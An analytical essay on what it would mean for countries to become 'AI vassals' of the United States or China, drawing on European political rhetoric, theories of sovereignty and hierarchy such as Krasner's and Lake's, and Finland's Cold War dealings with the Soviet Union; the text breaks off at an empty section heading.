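# Finlandization, protectorates and client states as models for life under an AI hegemon

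## What does it mean to call a country an AI vassal?

"AI vassal" is a polemical term for a country that depends so heavily on another country's artificial intelligence that it can no longer decide for itself. In medieval Europe, a vassal owed a lord service, usually military, and received protection and often land in return. Politicians, company founders and researchers now apply the word to countries without frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of these models.

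Long before AI, many states were independent in law but dependent in fact. Finland, which bordered the Soviet Union, kept its own parliament during the Cold War but took care not to oppose Moscow in foreign policy. Japan has relied on American forces for its defence since the Second World War. Britain took over the defence and foreign relations of princes in India and the Persian Gulf but left them much of their power at home. Soviet leaders decided which party would govern in eastern Europe. These states gave up quite different things, which is why it helps to ask what exactly people fear when they call a country an AI vassal.

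### Who uses the word, and what they want

On 12 May 2026 Arthur Mensch, who co-founded and runs the French AI company Mistral, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. His last substantial remark was that Europe had to win back a sustainable share of the AI and cloud computing market, or else "we are going to become a vassal state" (translated from the official transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He had described the dangers earlier in the hearing. A foreign supplier could cut off AI that runs essential services, and a foreign government could deny France the AI that armies already use for intelligence work and battlefield decisions. Models built elsewhere also carry their makers' biases into language and culture. Finally, Mensch expects Europe to spend the equivalent of a tenth of its wage bill on AI within three or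 four years, about a trillion a year, and if it spends that on imports, the money will fund research elsewhere.

The trillion figure is imprecise. Later in the same hearing, Mensch said €8 trillion a year in revenue was at stake, based on 400 million people at €10,000 each, but that comes to €4 trillion. He also has a commercial interest, since Mistral makes about 75% of its revenue in Europe and he asked the deputies to steer public purchasing towards European AI. That doesn't make him wrong, and most of his testimony was more careful than its closing phrase. He conceded that Europe needs some foreign suppliers to compete, and he described sovereignty as having leverage, such as exports that the other side needs, rather than as isolation.

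Emmanuel Macron had used the word six months before, at a Berlin summit in November 2025. The French president said Europe did not want to be "the client" of American or Chinese providers, and called this "a refusal of being a vassal". He wanted a "European preference" in technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *Europe refuses to be tech ‘vassal’ of China and US* (2025). France, the home of Mistral, would benefit from such a preference. Science|Business reported that a week later, in Paris, he urged public authorities and industry to support European AI systems. His Berlin remark moved from "client", here meaning a customer, to "vassal", meaning a subordinate, without explaining how one leads to the other.

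Members of the European Parliament prefer "colony". Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, holds that Europe is already a "digital colony" of the United States and should cut its dependence on American technology services from 80% to 40% by 2030, as Schaefer reported in *How the EU became a digital colony* (2026). An earlier parliamentary report on AI, which EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* summarised with comments from Voss, described becoming a colony as a future risk, and named China as well as the United States as a possible ruler. It cited dangers to Europe's political stability, social security and individual liberties. Voss doesn't sell AI models, but he wants more industrial policy, new procurement rules and more money for risky technology, and calling Europe a colony makes a better case for these than citing a trade deficit does. Members of other parties also use the phrase.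 Alexandra Geese, a German Green, used it to Schaefer, and in the same week Renew Europe (2026), the Parliament's liberal group, quoted its Polish member Michał Kobosko on "the risk of becoming a digital colony".

*The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), an essay in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, warned that the AI revolution could consign much of the world to "technological vassalage." Both writers work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. By their count, the United States and China employ 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers and control 90% of its computing power. Other countries therefore use frontier AI only with the permission of two governments, suffer its disruptions whether or not they share the gains, and have few means of shaping it. They cannot stockpile AI as they do oil, because each query to a frontier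 system runs on somebody else's machines at that moment. Alongside its warning to countries such as France and India, the essay advises Washington to make alignment with American AI attractive and to stop using access as a threat.

The French inquiry adopted its report on 8 July 2026, and Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* summed up the finding as a France "vassalisée". The inquiry's rapporteur, Chatelain (2026), was more exact, writing in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* that digital dependence built up silently over decades and has now become another means of making threats, like imported energy or tariffs.

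### Digital colonialism

An academic literature uses the word "colony" for digital dependence, and Michael Kwet, a South African scholar, wrote one of its most cited articles. His later essay *Digital colonialism* defines the term as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. A handful of mostly American corporations can dominate in this way because they own the software, the server farms and part of the undersea cables, which lets them collect what passes through them.

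According to Kwet, these companies take data from the poorer countries of the Global South to train AI systems, and collect rents there on patents and brands. They also buy cheap labour, such as that of content moderators in India, who may earn as little as $3,500 a year, and depend on minerals such as cobalt, more than 70% of which comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Better data improves their services, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Free software once offered a way out because anyone could run and alter it, but that freedom is of little use when the program runs on a corporation's computers. Kwet's main case is the South African school system, where Microsoft holds contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments and trains teachers to use its products.

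Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who write of "data colonialism", see users as the colonised, whereas Kwet sees nations. In their account, companies appropriate information about people's activities and habits on terms that users have formally accepted but that favour the company. According to *Digital Bandung*, a critical survey of this literature in The Ideas Letter, they compare clicking "I agree" to the *Requerimiento*, a text offering submission or enslavement that Spanish conquerors read aloud to indigenous people who understood none of it. Neither version quite matches Voss's, in which the colony is one of the richest regions in the world and its complaint is that it buys too much from another.

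An obvious objection to the analogy is that colonial rule rested on violence. Kwet's own description of classic colonialism includes Europeans seizing and settling foreign land, forts, gunboats and military conquest. The digital counterparts in his essay are server farms, cables and platforms, which mostly spread by contract. The Ideas Letter adds that people under direct colonial rule could hardly overlook their subordination, whereas most users never notice their data being harvested. Anyone defending the analogy has to say that these users have internalised their oppression. Users also enjoy the services for which they supposedly give up their freedom, and more than half of Americans partly own the companies through shares or pensions.

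A defender of Kwet could reply that he summarises colonialism as control of territory and infrastructure, the extraction of labour, knowledge and commodities, and the exercise of state power. On this view gunboats were only a means, and a cheaper one might work. But because the summary includes state power, the defender has to show that a government uses the infrastructure to rule, not just that a company profits from it. Kwet does point to PRISM, the American surveillance programme through which large technology companies shared information with the National Security Agency, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. PRISM is evidence of large-scale spying, but it is less clear whether it amounts to rule.

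The same survey points out that empires seldom ran everything from the centre, which matters more for states than for users. Empires delegated to local authorities and tried to get the most for the least outlay. Historically, then, a vassal did not take orders on everything, and the useful question is which decisions it kept.

### Buying, being open to coercion, being commanded

"Vassal" and "colony" cover at least three conditions, each of which can exist without the others. The mildest is buying from a foreign supplier. For example, Schaefer reports that in January 2026 more than 80% of Europeans who used AI chatbots relied on ChatGPT. Such dependence can do harm even when nobody intends it. An outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 took systems of the European Commission offline. But most countries also import their airliners, and few people call them colonies for that reason.

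A buyer can be coerced when the supplier's government can stop the supply, the buyer cannot replace it in time, and the buyer has nothing comparable to withhold. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Schaefer that Washington might escalate by limiting chip exports and access to models and cloud capacity, and he thought Europe could do little about it at present. The third condition is doubtful in Europe's case, because the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the advanced lithography machines that chipmakers need, and Brussels could in an extreme case stop their export.

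Governments do use this kind of leverage. Winter-Levy and Leicht write that the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 over British food safety standards. Brookings notes that an American directive in June 2026 required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. In February 2026, Winter-Levy and Leicht judged that a cut-off would do limited harm for now, because few hospitals, power grids or military systems needed frontier AI to function. They expected the harm to grow as more of these systems came to depend on it.

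Command is different in kind from coercion, where a government can refuse a demand and accept the consequences. Under command, it follows instructions on one matter after another without a fresh threat each time, because it accepts the stronger state's right to give them or because its officials know what refusal would bring. A prince who had signed away his foreign relations, for example, did not negotiate each treaty. Mensch's word, "vassal", implies command, but most of what he described under oath was exposure to coercion, along with a large import bill.

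An AI hegemon is a state whose lead in AI lets it set terms that other states cannot refuse without intolerable harm. Even a long lead would not make a state a hegemon if the second-best model were good enough for most purposes, because other states could then refuse its terms. The definition excludes companies, although Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes Brazil, Mexico, India and South Africa as trying to avoid vassalage "to either Silicon Valley or Shenzhen", which are clusters of companies. A company can raise its prices or withdraw a product, but it would normally need a government's backing to make another country change its food standards.

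A middle power has real economic or diplomatic weight but does not lead in frontier AI. Winter-Levy and Leicht give France, India and the United Kingdom as examples. When two states lead the field, a middle power refused by one can at least try the other, an option it would lose under a single hegemon. Malaysia, for example, courts investment from both leading states.

### Five forms of dependent state

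Historians and diplomats have better terms than "colony" for states that remain formally sovereign but lose some of their freedom, and each term has one identifying feature.

A vassal owes service to a lord, who protects him and can demand men or money, as the Ottoman sultans demanded tribute from the princes of Wallachia. In the AI debate, Mensch comes closest to describing such a service when he talks about a trillion a year leaving to fund research abroad, though the buyers would get something for their money.

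A protectorate has handed over its defence and foreign relations, usually by treaty, and keeps some internal rule. A client state has not signed away these powers and is formally sovereign, but it relies on a stronger state, its patron, for security, money or the survival of its government. A satellite state is also sovereign on paper, but the dominant power determines its ruling party and political system. By contrast, a Finlandized state, named after Cold War Finland, keeps its own political system and avoids opposing the foreign policy of a powerful neighbour.

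Real countries do not always fit one definition. A protectorate's ruler may also need his protector's money, and a client may drift towards being a satellite if the patron starts choosing its ministers. The distinctions still matter, because a satellite has lost the control over its own government that a Finlandized state keeps, and a speaker who says "vassal" could mean either.

### Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty

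Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, argued in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) that people use the word "sovereignty" for four different things. International legal sovereignty means that other states recognize the country as their legal equal and sign treaties with it. Westphalian sovereignty, named after the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, means that no outside power has authority over how the country governs itself. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the country's borders, such as goods, people, money and ideas. Domestic sovereignty is the government's authority at home and its ability to exercise it.

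A state can have one kind of sovereignty and lack another. Taiwan's government runs the island without outside rule, yet most states do not recognise it. Somalia kept its recognition through the 1990s while no government controlled the country. Communist Poland had embassies, a seat at the United Nations, well-guarded borders and an effective police force, but it was not free from outside interference. Krasner thought that breaches of non-interference had been common for as long as rulers had professed the principle, which is why his title includes the word "hypocrisy". On his view, a country that wants undivided sovereignty over its AI wants something few states have had in any area.

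He also distinguished three ways in which rulers lose non-interference. They may agree to a contract because they expect to gain by it, though refusing would leave things as they were. A stronger state may coerce them, so that they can refuse but would end up worse off than before. Or it may impose its will on rulers too weak to resist at all.

AI makes this line hard to draw. A government that adopts a foreign model signs an ordinary contract and gains from it. Some years later, its tax office and hospitals depend on the model. Winter-Levy and Leicht describe what a cut-off would then involve: degraded government systems, businesses that stop working overnight, and months or years spent looking for a replacement. The country can no longer return to where it started by turning down the supplier's new terms, so a renewal that looks like the first contract on paper can work as coercion, even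 if nobody has made a threat. The country still has its international recognition and its police, and no foreigner has formal authority over it. But it has lost some control over a service that crosses its border, and the open question is whether it will lose the other kinds of sovereignty too.

### Six domains

Graduated sovereignty means that a state can govern itself in some domains and be subordinate in others. Krasner's categories show that a state can have one kind of sovereignty without another, but they are too coarse for comparing dependent states. Two countries may both be subject to outside interference, but if one cannot choose its government and the other cannot choose its allies, their citizens would lead very different lives. Comparing the countries by area of policy shows this difference.

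| Domain | What an independent state decides | A sign of subordination |
|---|---|---|
| Political system | Who governs, and under what constitution | The stronger state vetoes a party or picks a minister |
| Economic policy | Taxes, ownership, trade and suppliers | The stronger state dictates trading partners or prices |
| Foreign policy | Treaties, alliances and votes in international bodies | The government clears its positions abroad first |
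| Defence | Whether to arm, whom to host, when to fight | Foreign officers control bases or key weapons |
| Public speech | What press, parties and publishers may say | Editors avoid criticising the stronger state |
| Ability to leave | Whether to end the relationship | The stronger state answers an exit with force or ruin |

The fears about AI fall into several rows of this table. Mensch's concerns about an army without AI and about the import bill belong under defence and economic policy respectively. His worry about models that shape language and ethics is closest to public speech, although a biased model is very different from a frightened editor. The European Parliament's report refers to political stability, so the fears it describes extend to the political system.

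The rows do not matter equally and cannot simply be added up. A country may give up control of its defence and grow rich under another state's protection, and its voters may think that a fair exchange. The ability to leave matters especially because it affects how secure the other five are. If a government can end the relationship without doing the country unbearable harm, its concessions elsewhere are partly its own choice, and it can take them back when the patron asks for more. Without that option, a country may still have a free press and its own elections, but only for as long as the stronger state sees no reason to interfere.

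## How do scholars measure one state's authority over another?

Most theories of international relations assume anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. On this view, nobody has the right to give a sovereign state orders, so a weak country that obeys a strong one is either yielding to pressure or pursuing its own interests. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), the American political scientist David Lake accepted that the world has no government but argued that one state can still have authority over another.

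Authority is usually understood as conferred by law, but it can also rest on an exchange. Lake's article *Regional hierarchy* (2009) illustrates the legal kind with Arnold Schwarzenegger, an actor who could command California's officials once he won an office that carried that power. No such office exists among states. In the other kind, which Lake calls relational, the dominant state supplies order: protection from violence, reasonably secure property and some assurance that others will keep their promises. In return, the subordinate state obeys the commands that this order requires and accepts the dominant state's right to give them. The dominant state loses its claim to obedience if it stops providing protection, but while the arrangement lasts, a subordinate can expect punishment for defying a legitimate command.

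Authority of this kind is rarely complete. A government might accept an order not to ally with its protector's rivals but refuse an order to join its protector's war. Lake therefore measures hierarchy by how many of a state's actions another state can rightfully command. Graduated sovereignty describes the same relationship from the subordinate state's side.

### Two scales and four indicators

Lake measures authority on one scale for security and another for economics. The security scale runs from diplomacy, where each state decides for itself, to the protectorate. The economic scale runs from ordinary market exchange to dependency, where the dominant state controls broad areas of economic policy. Arrangements that only forbid the subordinate to ally or trade with other great powers fall partway along both scales. A state near the far end of both belongs to an empire.

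A right to command isn't directly observable, so Lake looks for arrangements that would give the United States control and that the other state could in principle have declined. He uses two indicators for each scale, with data from 1950 to 2000.

| Indicator | Calculation | Highest score in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| American troops | Troops in the country ÷ its population | Panama |
| Independent alliances | 1 ÷ (1 + number of allies that are not also American allies); zero for a country not allied with the United States | Nearly all of the Americas and western Europe |
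| Exchange rate | Four steps: floating, crawling peg to the dollar, fixed to the dollar, dollar adopted or fully backing the currency | Eleven countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
| Trade dependence | Trade with the United States as a share of GDP, minus the same shares for Britain, China, France and Russia; negative results count as zero | Canada |

He divides each indicator by its highest value in 1995, adds the two in each pair, and rescales the sum so that the top country in 1995 scores one. Scores in other years can exceed one.

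Japan shows how the security index works. Its only military ally is the United States, so it has no independent allies and scores 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1, the maximum. In 1995 it hosted about 39,000 American troops among 125 million people, or 0.3 per thousand. Panama had roughly 8,000 among 2.7 million, or about 3 per thousand. Dividing Japan's rate by Panama's gives Japan a score of roughly 0.1 on this indicator and a total of 1.1. Panama scores 1 on both indicators, so dividing Japan's total by Panama's total of 2 gives about 0.55. This is an estimate from rounded figures rather than Lake's own value, though he puts Japan well above most of East Asia.

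Nearly all of Japan's score comes from its lack of other allies. A Latin American country with no American soldiers and no allies outside the hemisphere's defence pact would get 0.5, almost as much as Japan, which hosts one of the largest American deployments in the world. Dividing troop numbers by population makes sense if a garrison has less influence in a larger country. But one of Lake's reasons for counting troops is that an attack launched from a base makes the host a target, and a larger population doesn't reduce that danger.

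Japan would now score zero on the trade indicator because in recent years it has traded more with China than with the United States, even though either country could hurt it badly by cutting off trade. Hassan (2016), in the Munich bachelor's thesis *Hierarchy in International Relations*, proposed using the dominant state's share of a country's total trade instead, which would at least reflect this exposure.

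### What Lake found

If subordinate states receive protection, they should need to spend less on their own defence. Lake's *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007) found that they spend significantly less as a share of GDP. *Rules and Enforcement*, a set of online teaching notes that has not been peer reviewed, reruns his data with a different statistical model, allowing for income, democracy, military strength, other alliances and current disputes. The coefficient on the security index is −1.46 on a logarithmic scale, so a country with a score of one would spend about 77% less than a similar country with a score of zero (e^−1.46 ≈ 0.23). The 95% interval for that reduction is wide, from about 38% to 91%. At Japan's estimated score of 0.55, the reduction would be about 55%. Economic hierarchy had no detectable effect on defence spending.

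In *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, however, DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021) describe the evidence that alliances lower military spending as mixed. Allen, Flynn and Vandusky-Allen (2015) found that the effect of American troops on a host's military spending depends on how many other troops the United States keeps in the surrounding region. A country might spend less on its military because of American troops in a neighboring country, and a measure that counts only troops on its own territory would miss this.

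In his article, Lake reports three further effects but not their size. Subordinate states trade more, especially with other subordinates of the same power. They are also more likely to receive the dominant state's help in a crisis and to join its wars. He tested these claims with separate datasets of crises, pairs of states and wartime coalitions, which he lists on the *Data* page for his book.

Joining a war is the most direct evidence of obedience, because it is a burden that often brings the subordinate state little benefit. Lake interprets the Latin American states' decisions to follow the United States into the world wars, many of them without sending soldiers, as a show of respect for American authority. Some of them had a more practical motive in the Second World War. Several declared war only in February 1945, when they had to do so to be invited to the founding conference of the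 United Nations.

Lake's theory also predicts that a dominant state will punish defiance and that other subordinates will approve. His main example is Cuba. In 1962, after the Cuban revolution, the Organization of American States declared Marxism-Leninism incompatible with the inter-American system, with only Cuba voting against. In 1964 it imposed sanctions on all trade with Cuba except food and medicine. When American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965 to keep the left from power, the organisation turned the operation into an Inter-American Peace Force within days, later under Brazilian command. The Latin American contingent never reached 14% of the size of the American one. These votes suggest that governments accepted Washington's right to act, but the Dominican vote came after the troops had landed, when opposing the invasion would have achieved little. Lake himself calls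 the organisation largely an instrument of the United States.

A footnote in the same article contains what is probably the most serious statistical problem. When Lake controls for region, so that he is largely comparing neighbours, the effects of hierarchy usually stop being statistically significant. He attributes this to hierarchy clustering by region. Nearly every country in the Americas is subordinate to some degree, which leaves little variation to compare. He may be right, but countries in the Americas also have few powerful enemies nearby, unlike those in the Middle East, and that alone could explain their low defence spending.

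### Does dependence amount to consent?

Lake infers acceptance partly from inaction. If a government fails for decades to find other trading partners, he takes this as "tacit acceptance" of the dominant state's influence. But a government that tried to diversify and failed would get the same score as one that is content with its dependence. Canada scored as the country most economically subordinate to the United States in 1995, but much of that result reflects geography, and it is weak evidence of whether Canadian ministers thought they had a duty to obey.

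Lake's security index can show that a state is exposed to another's power, but it cannot distinguish a protectorate that accepts its position from a satellite that would leave if it could. Lake does not apply the index to the Soviet Union, but doing so makes the problem clear. In the 1980s East Germany had well over 300,000 Soviet soldiers among fewer than 17 million people, several times Panama's ratio, and its allies were also Moscow's. It would have scored far above any American ally of 1995. Finland, which had no Soviet bases after 1956, would have scored zero for troops, even though its politicians were careful not to offend Moscow.

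Behaviour doesn't settle the matter either, because a state acts the same way whether it obeys out of duty or fear. Hassan acknowledges this but assumes that compliance reflects authority. A better test is whether a state stays loyal when the threat of punishment recedes. Once it became clear in 1989 that Soviet troops would not intervene, the eastern European states abandoned Moscow within months. NATO's European members stayed in the alliance after the Soviet Union had gone, and Lake still counted Britain and Germany among America's subordinates in 2000. The contrast supports Lake's view that at least some subordination rests on consent.

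The conference paper *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* proposes judging a relationship by whether it involves domination or coercion, rather than by consent. The distinction comes from republican political theory, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere at will, even if it never does. A country with a generous protector that never threatens it is still dominated if it cannot stop the protector from changing its mind. This idea fits AI suppliers fairly well, since a government could have uninterrupted access for years on terms that someone else can rewrite.

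It also matters who consents. Lake's earlier work described a bargain between the dominant state and the citizens of the subordinate one. His *Indirect Rule* (2024) describes a narrower bargain, in which a group inside the client state adopts the dominant state's preferred policies in return for its support. He draws on American relations with the Caribbean and Central America, western Europe and the Arab Middle East. A ruling faction can gladly accept foreign authority that most of the population would refuse, and troop numbers and exchange rates don't measure whose consent that authority rests on.

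### The pattern of ties

Lake's indices measure each country's tie to the United States separately. Daniel Nexon, working with Thomas Wright and later with Alexander Cooley, pays more attention to how the ties fit together. In the type of empire they describe, the centre deals with each subordinate on different terms and through local intermediaries, while the subordinates have few ties to one another, like a wheel with spokes and no rim. This helps the centre because revolts are less likely to spread and subordinates cannot easily compare bargains. Cooley and Nexon applied the idea to America's overseas bases, where host governments that learn what others receive have grounds to ask for more.

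The two approaches disagree about whether a dominant state benefits when its subordinates are in contact. Lake argues that subordinates' joint approval strengthens the dominant state's authority, as the votes on Cuba did. Cooley and Nexon argue that contact lets subordinates bargain together. Lake's account of early NATO gives some support to both views. The alliance collectively endorsed American command, but Washington also got its way by threatening to rearm West Germany alone, which played on its neighbours' fears.

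More recent studies have taken up the network idea. Beardsley, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchy and the provision of order in international politics*, treat hierarchy as a property of the whole web of dealings among states, and argue that this can reveal constraints on a state that researchers don't otherwise observe. Scholars also disagree about what counts as hierarchy. McConaughey, Musgrave and Nexon argue that only hierarchies of governance, not other kinds of ranking, challenge the standard picture of states under anarchy. *Embedded authority*, another network study, also holds that inequality is not enough and that the dominant state must exercise some control. By that standard, a large lead in AI would not by itself give the leader authority over anyone.

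### An index of AI dependence

Lake's alliance formula can be applied to AI almost unchanged. Suppose a country buys its frontier AI from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three are subject to the US government, so the country has no supplier independent of it and scores 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1. Adding Mistral would halve the score, provided that Mistral's models could do the same work. The American directive on Anthropic's models shows why it makes sense to count governments rather than companies.

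The equivalent of foreign troops would be computing that runs essential services and that another state can shut down. An index would also need to record how long a replacement would take, because a ministry that can switch models in a week is less dependent than one that needs two years. It should distinguish models that run on their maker's servers from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. A foreign government can block the next version of an open-weight model but can't easily take back the copy a country already has. To measure authority and not just exposure, researchers would also have to list the leading state's demands and note which ones other governments obeyed.

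The best-known dataset is the Sovereign AI Index, launched in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its methodology paper, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), limits it to government-backed projects outside the United States and China. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the index covered 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) finds that more than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involve an American company. American companies therefore take part in roughly half of all these efforts to become less dependent. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's makers, examines the foreign open-weight models behind such projects.

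These figures are useful, but they cover what governments are building, not what their hospitals and tax offices use. A country with no project would not appear, even if it relied entirely on American models. Spending is also a poor guide, because the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment in CNAS's data, and most of the money spent on a national data centre may go to imported chips.

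*Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani 2026) comes closer to measuring dependence, though it covers only 12 countries and blocs. It examines energy, computing power, chips, data, models and critical minerals, and rates both autonomy (control over AI capabilities) and resilience (the ability to sustain them through shocks). Resilience is close to what a government needs to know before it refuses a demand, but neither Mulani's ratings nor the CNAS project counts would show whether it did refuse.

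## How did Finland live beside the Soviet Union, and what did it keep?

Moscow made demands of Finland for more than forty years, and historians know how the Finns answered the most important ones. Those answers show what a dependent state agreed to and what it refused.

Finland belonged to the Russian Empire until 1917. The Soviet Union invaded it in November 1939 and took part of its south-east in the peace of March 1940, which ended the Winter War. In 1941 Finland joined Germany's attack on the Soviet Union to get the land back. A Soviet offensive in the summer of 1944 forced the Finns to retreat, but they halted it well short of Helsinki and signed an armistice in September. The Red Army occupied Hungary and Romania, the other two Soviet neighbours that had fought beside Germany, but it never occupied Finland.

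The terms were still harsh. Finland had fewer than four million people and had to house more than 400,000 refugees from the land it gave up. It leased the Porkkala peninsula, about 30 kilometres from Helsinki, to the Soviet Union as a naval base for fifty years. The 1947 peace treaty set the rent at five million marks a year. Finland also owed reparations in goods, which averaged more than 2% of national output a year until 1952, according to the Library of Congress's Country Studies. About two-thirds of these goods had to come from shipbuilding and metalworking, which Finland had only partly developed, so it expanded both industries to supply the Soviet Union.

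A Control Commission under Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's closest associates, supervised the armistice until September 1947. The armistice legalised the Communist Party, whose electoral alliance won 51 of the 200 seats in parliament in March 1945. A communist, Yrjö Leino, became interior minister and took charge of the security police. Communists elsewhere in eastern Europe used interior ministries to take over the state, but they had the support of Soviet troops.

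Juho Kusti Paasikivi, prime minister from 1944 and president from 1946 to 1956, was a conservative who had urged concessions to Stalin before the Winter War. He believed that the Soviet interest in Finland was mainly military, because Moscow wanted to prevent an attack on Leningrad through Finnish territory. He thought that if Finland satisfied that interest, it would have a better chance of refusing other demands. His successor, Urho Kekkonen, held office until 1982 and continued the policy, which Finns call the Paasikivi–Kekkonen line.

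### The treaty of 1948

On 22 February 1948, Stalin proposed a pact with Finland against a future German attack, like those Hungary and Romania had signed that month (Stalin, 1948, *Letter to the State President of Finland, Paasikivi*). He offered to send his negotiators to Helsinki if that was more convenient. Communists were seizing power in Prague the same week, and many Finns wondered whether their country would be next.

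The treaty Finland signed on 6 April was quite different from its models. Korhonen (1973), in *Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance*, wrote that the first Soviet version would have created a military alliance and that hard bargaining in Moscow changed it. Marshal Mannerheim, the wartime commander and Paasikivi's predecessor as president, had already drafted a pact that allowed Soviet troops into Finland only to repel an attack on or through the country. The final treaty started from the same idea, according to Mannerheim.fi.

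The preamble recorded Finland's desire to stay outside the conflicts of the great powers. Article 1 applied only if Germany or one of its allies attacked Finland, or attacked the Soviet Union through Finland. Finland would then fight with all its forces, and the Soviet Union would help if needed, on terms that both governments agreed. Article 2 required the two governments to consult if such an attack threatened. Under Article 4, neither country could join an alliance against the other, which ruled out Finnish membership of NATO, founded a year later.

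The other articles were vaguer. The two countries affirmed the principles of the United Nations in Articles 3 and 7 and promised economic and cultural cooperation in Article 5. In Article 6 they promised to respect each other's independence and stay out of each other's internal affairs. The treaty was to last ten years, and the two governments extended it by twenty years in 1955, 1970 and 1983.

Finland avoided several promises that Soviet allies made. The Finns had no duty to fight if the Soviet Union went to war elsewhere and nobody attacked through Finland. They did not have to send troops abroad or clear their foreign policy with Moscow. Hungary's treaty promised troops if Germany attacked again and required consultation on all important international matters, according to Kultura.hu's *Exhibition Documents Hungarian-Soviet Cooperation*. Korhonen found similar duties in the treaties of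 Romania and four other Soviet allies, and a duty to defend socialism that Moscow added in later versions. He was a senior official in the Finnish foreign ministry writing for the Finnish treaty's 25th anniversary, so his view that it had not strained Finland's independence deserves more caution than his comparison of the texts.

The treaty's weak point was Article 2, because the two sides disagreed about who could decide that a threat existed. Finnish parliamentary committees held in the 1970s that both governments had to recognise the threat, that Soviet help was never automatic, and that it could not extend beyond Finnish territory. *From Aspiration to Consummation and Transition* (Möttölä, 2021) shows that Soviet views of the treaty shifted. In 1957 Soviet legal experts described it as a guarantee of Finnish neutrality. In the 1970s a book by pseudonymous writers close to the Soviet leadership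 called it a treaty on military cooperation, which took precedence over neutrality. Joint communiqués referred to Finland's policy of neutrality until 1970, but from 1971 Moscow would accept only a reference to Finland's "aspiration" to pursue such a policy.

Finnish experts disagreed about how to respond, and no war ever tested their views. One group, mostly scholars and political activists, wanted to convince Moscow that Finland would honour the military clauses, so that Soviet generals would see no need to move in first. The other, mostly officials, thought speculating about military cooperation undermined neutrality and preferred to rely on Finland's own army.

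### What Moscow demanded, and what it got

The first important Soviet demand came before the treaty, in July 1947, after Britain and France invited Finland to a conference on Marshall aid, the American programme for rebuilding Europe. Moscow objected, and Finland declined. The Control Commission was still in Helsinki and the Soviet Union had not yet ratified the peace treaty, so attending might have prolonged foreign supervision. The commission left two months later. American loans of more than $100 million partly replaced the Marshall aid and helped Finland deliver its reparations on time.

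In the spring of 1948, rumours spread that Finnish communists were planning a coup. It is not clear that they were, but Paasikivi brought enough troops into Helsinki to overpower Leino's police. The communists' alliance lost 13 seats in the July election, and the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm formed a government without them. Moscow attacked the new government constantly, but Paasikivi kept it in office.

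Fagerholm returned to power in August 1958 with a coalition that stretched from his own party to the conservatives. It again excluded the communists, although their alliance had just become the largest group in parliament. The Soviet leaders distrusted several of the Social Democrats. Their ambassador left Helsinki and they sent no replacement. They also suspended trade talks, which put jobs at risk in the industries that Finland had built up to pay reparations, but they didn't invoke the treaty or threaten force. In December, ministers from Kekkonen's Agrarian party resigned and the government fell. A minority government led by the Agrarians took office in January 1959, and Kekkonen met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Leningrad to restore relations. The episode became known as the "night frost", Khrushchev's term for it.

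*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a history of Finlandization in the German journal *Zeithistorische Forschungen*, blames Kekkonen for giving way so quickly in order to remove a government he disliked anyway. It points out that Paasikivi had defended Fagerholm's earlier government against similar complaints. The comparison supports the criticism, but imperfectly, because the earlier government consisted only of Social Democrats, whereas the 1958 coalition could not survive without Kekkonen's own party.

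The treaty's consultation clause was invoked only once. On 30 October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government proposed talks under Article 2, citing an alleged West German threat in the Baltic. Finland's presidential election was less than three months away. Social Democrats, conservatives and several smaller parties had united behind Olavi Honka, a former chancellor of justice, to try to defeat Kekkonen.

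President Kekkonen dissolved parliament and flew to Novosibirsk, where he argued that military talks would alarm Scandinavia. On 24 November Khrushchev agreed to postpone them, and Moscow never raised them again. In return, Kekkonen promised that Finland would keep a close watch on security in northern Europe. Honka withdrew the same day, leaving voters no other candidate with a serious chance of beating Kekkonen, who won easily.

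Historians still disagree about Kekkonen's part in the Note Crisis. Hannu Rautkallio argues that Moscow staged it at Kekkonen's request, so that he could show Finns that only he could handle the Russians. Juhani Suomi, Kekkonen's biographer, is his most consistent defender. Kekkonen benefited from the crisis, but that does not prove he arranged it. The Soviet leaders also wanted him to win, and they could have been worried about West Germany at the same time. Even if Kekkonen did not arrange the crisis, Honka's belief that withdrawing served the national interest still needs explaining. Most likely, he expected Moscow to punish Finland if he won.

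Soviet officers pressed for joint exercises or closer military ties in 1974 and 1978. On the second occasion the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, was visiting Helsinki and is said to have proposed joint exercises during a sauna. The Finnish government denied this, and Möttölä notes doubts about whether the Kremlin had approved the idea. The Finns refused every time. Lauri Sutela, the commander of the armed forces, sometimes kept President Kekkonen uninformed in case he weakened under pressure. Sutela's predecessor had offered Soviet officials a more flexible reading of the treaty in return for their support, and Kekkonen dismissed him.

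### A step west, a step east

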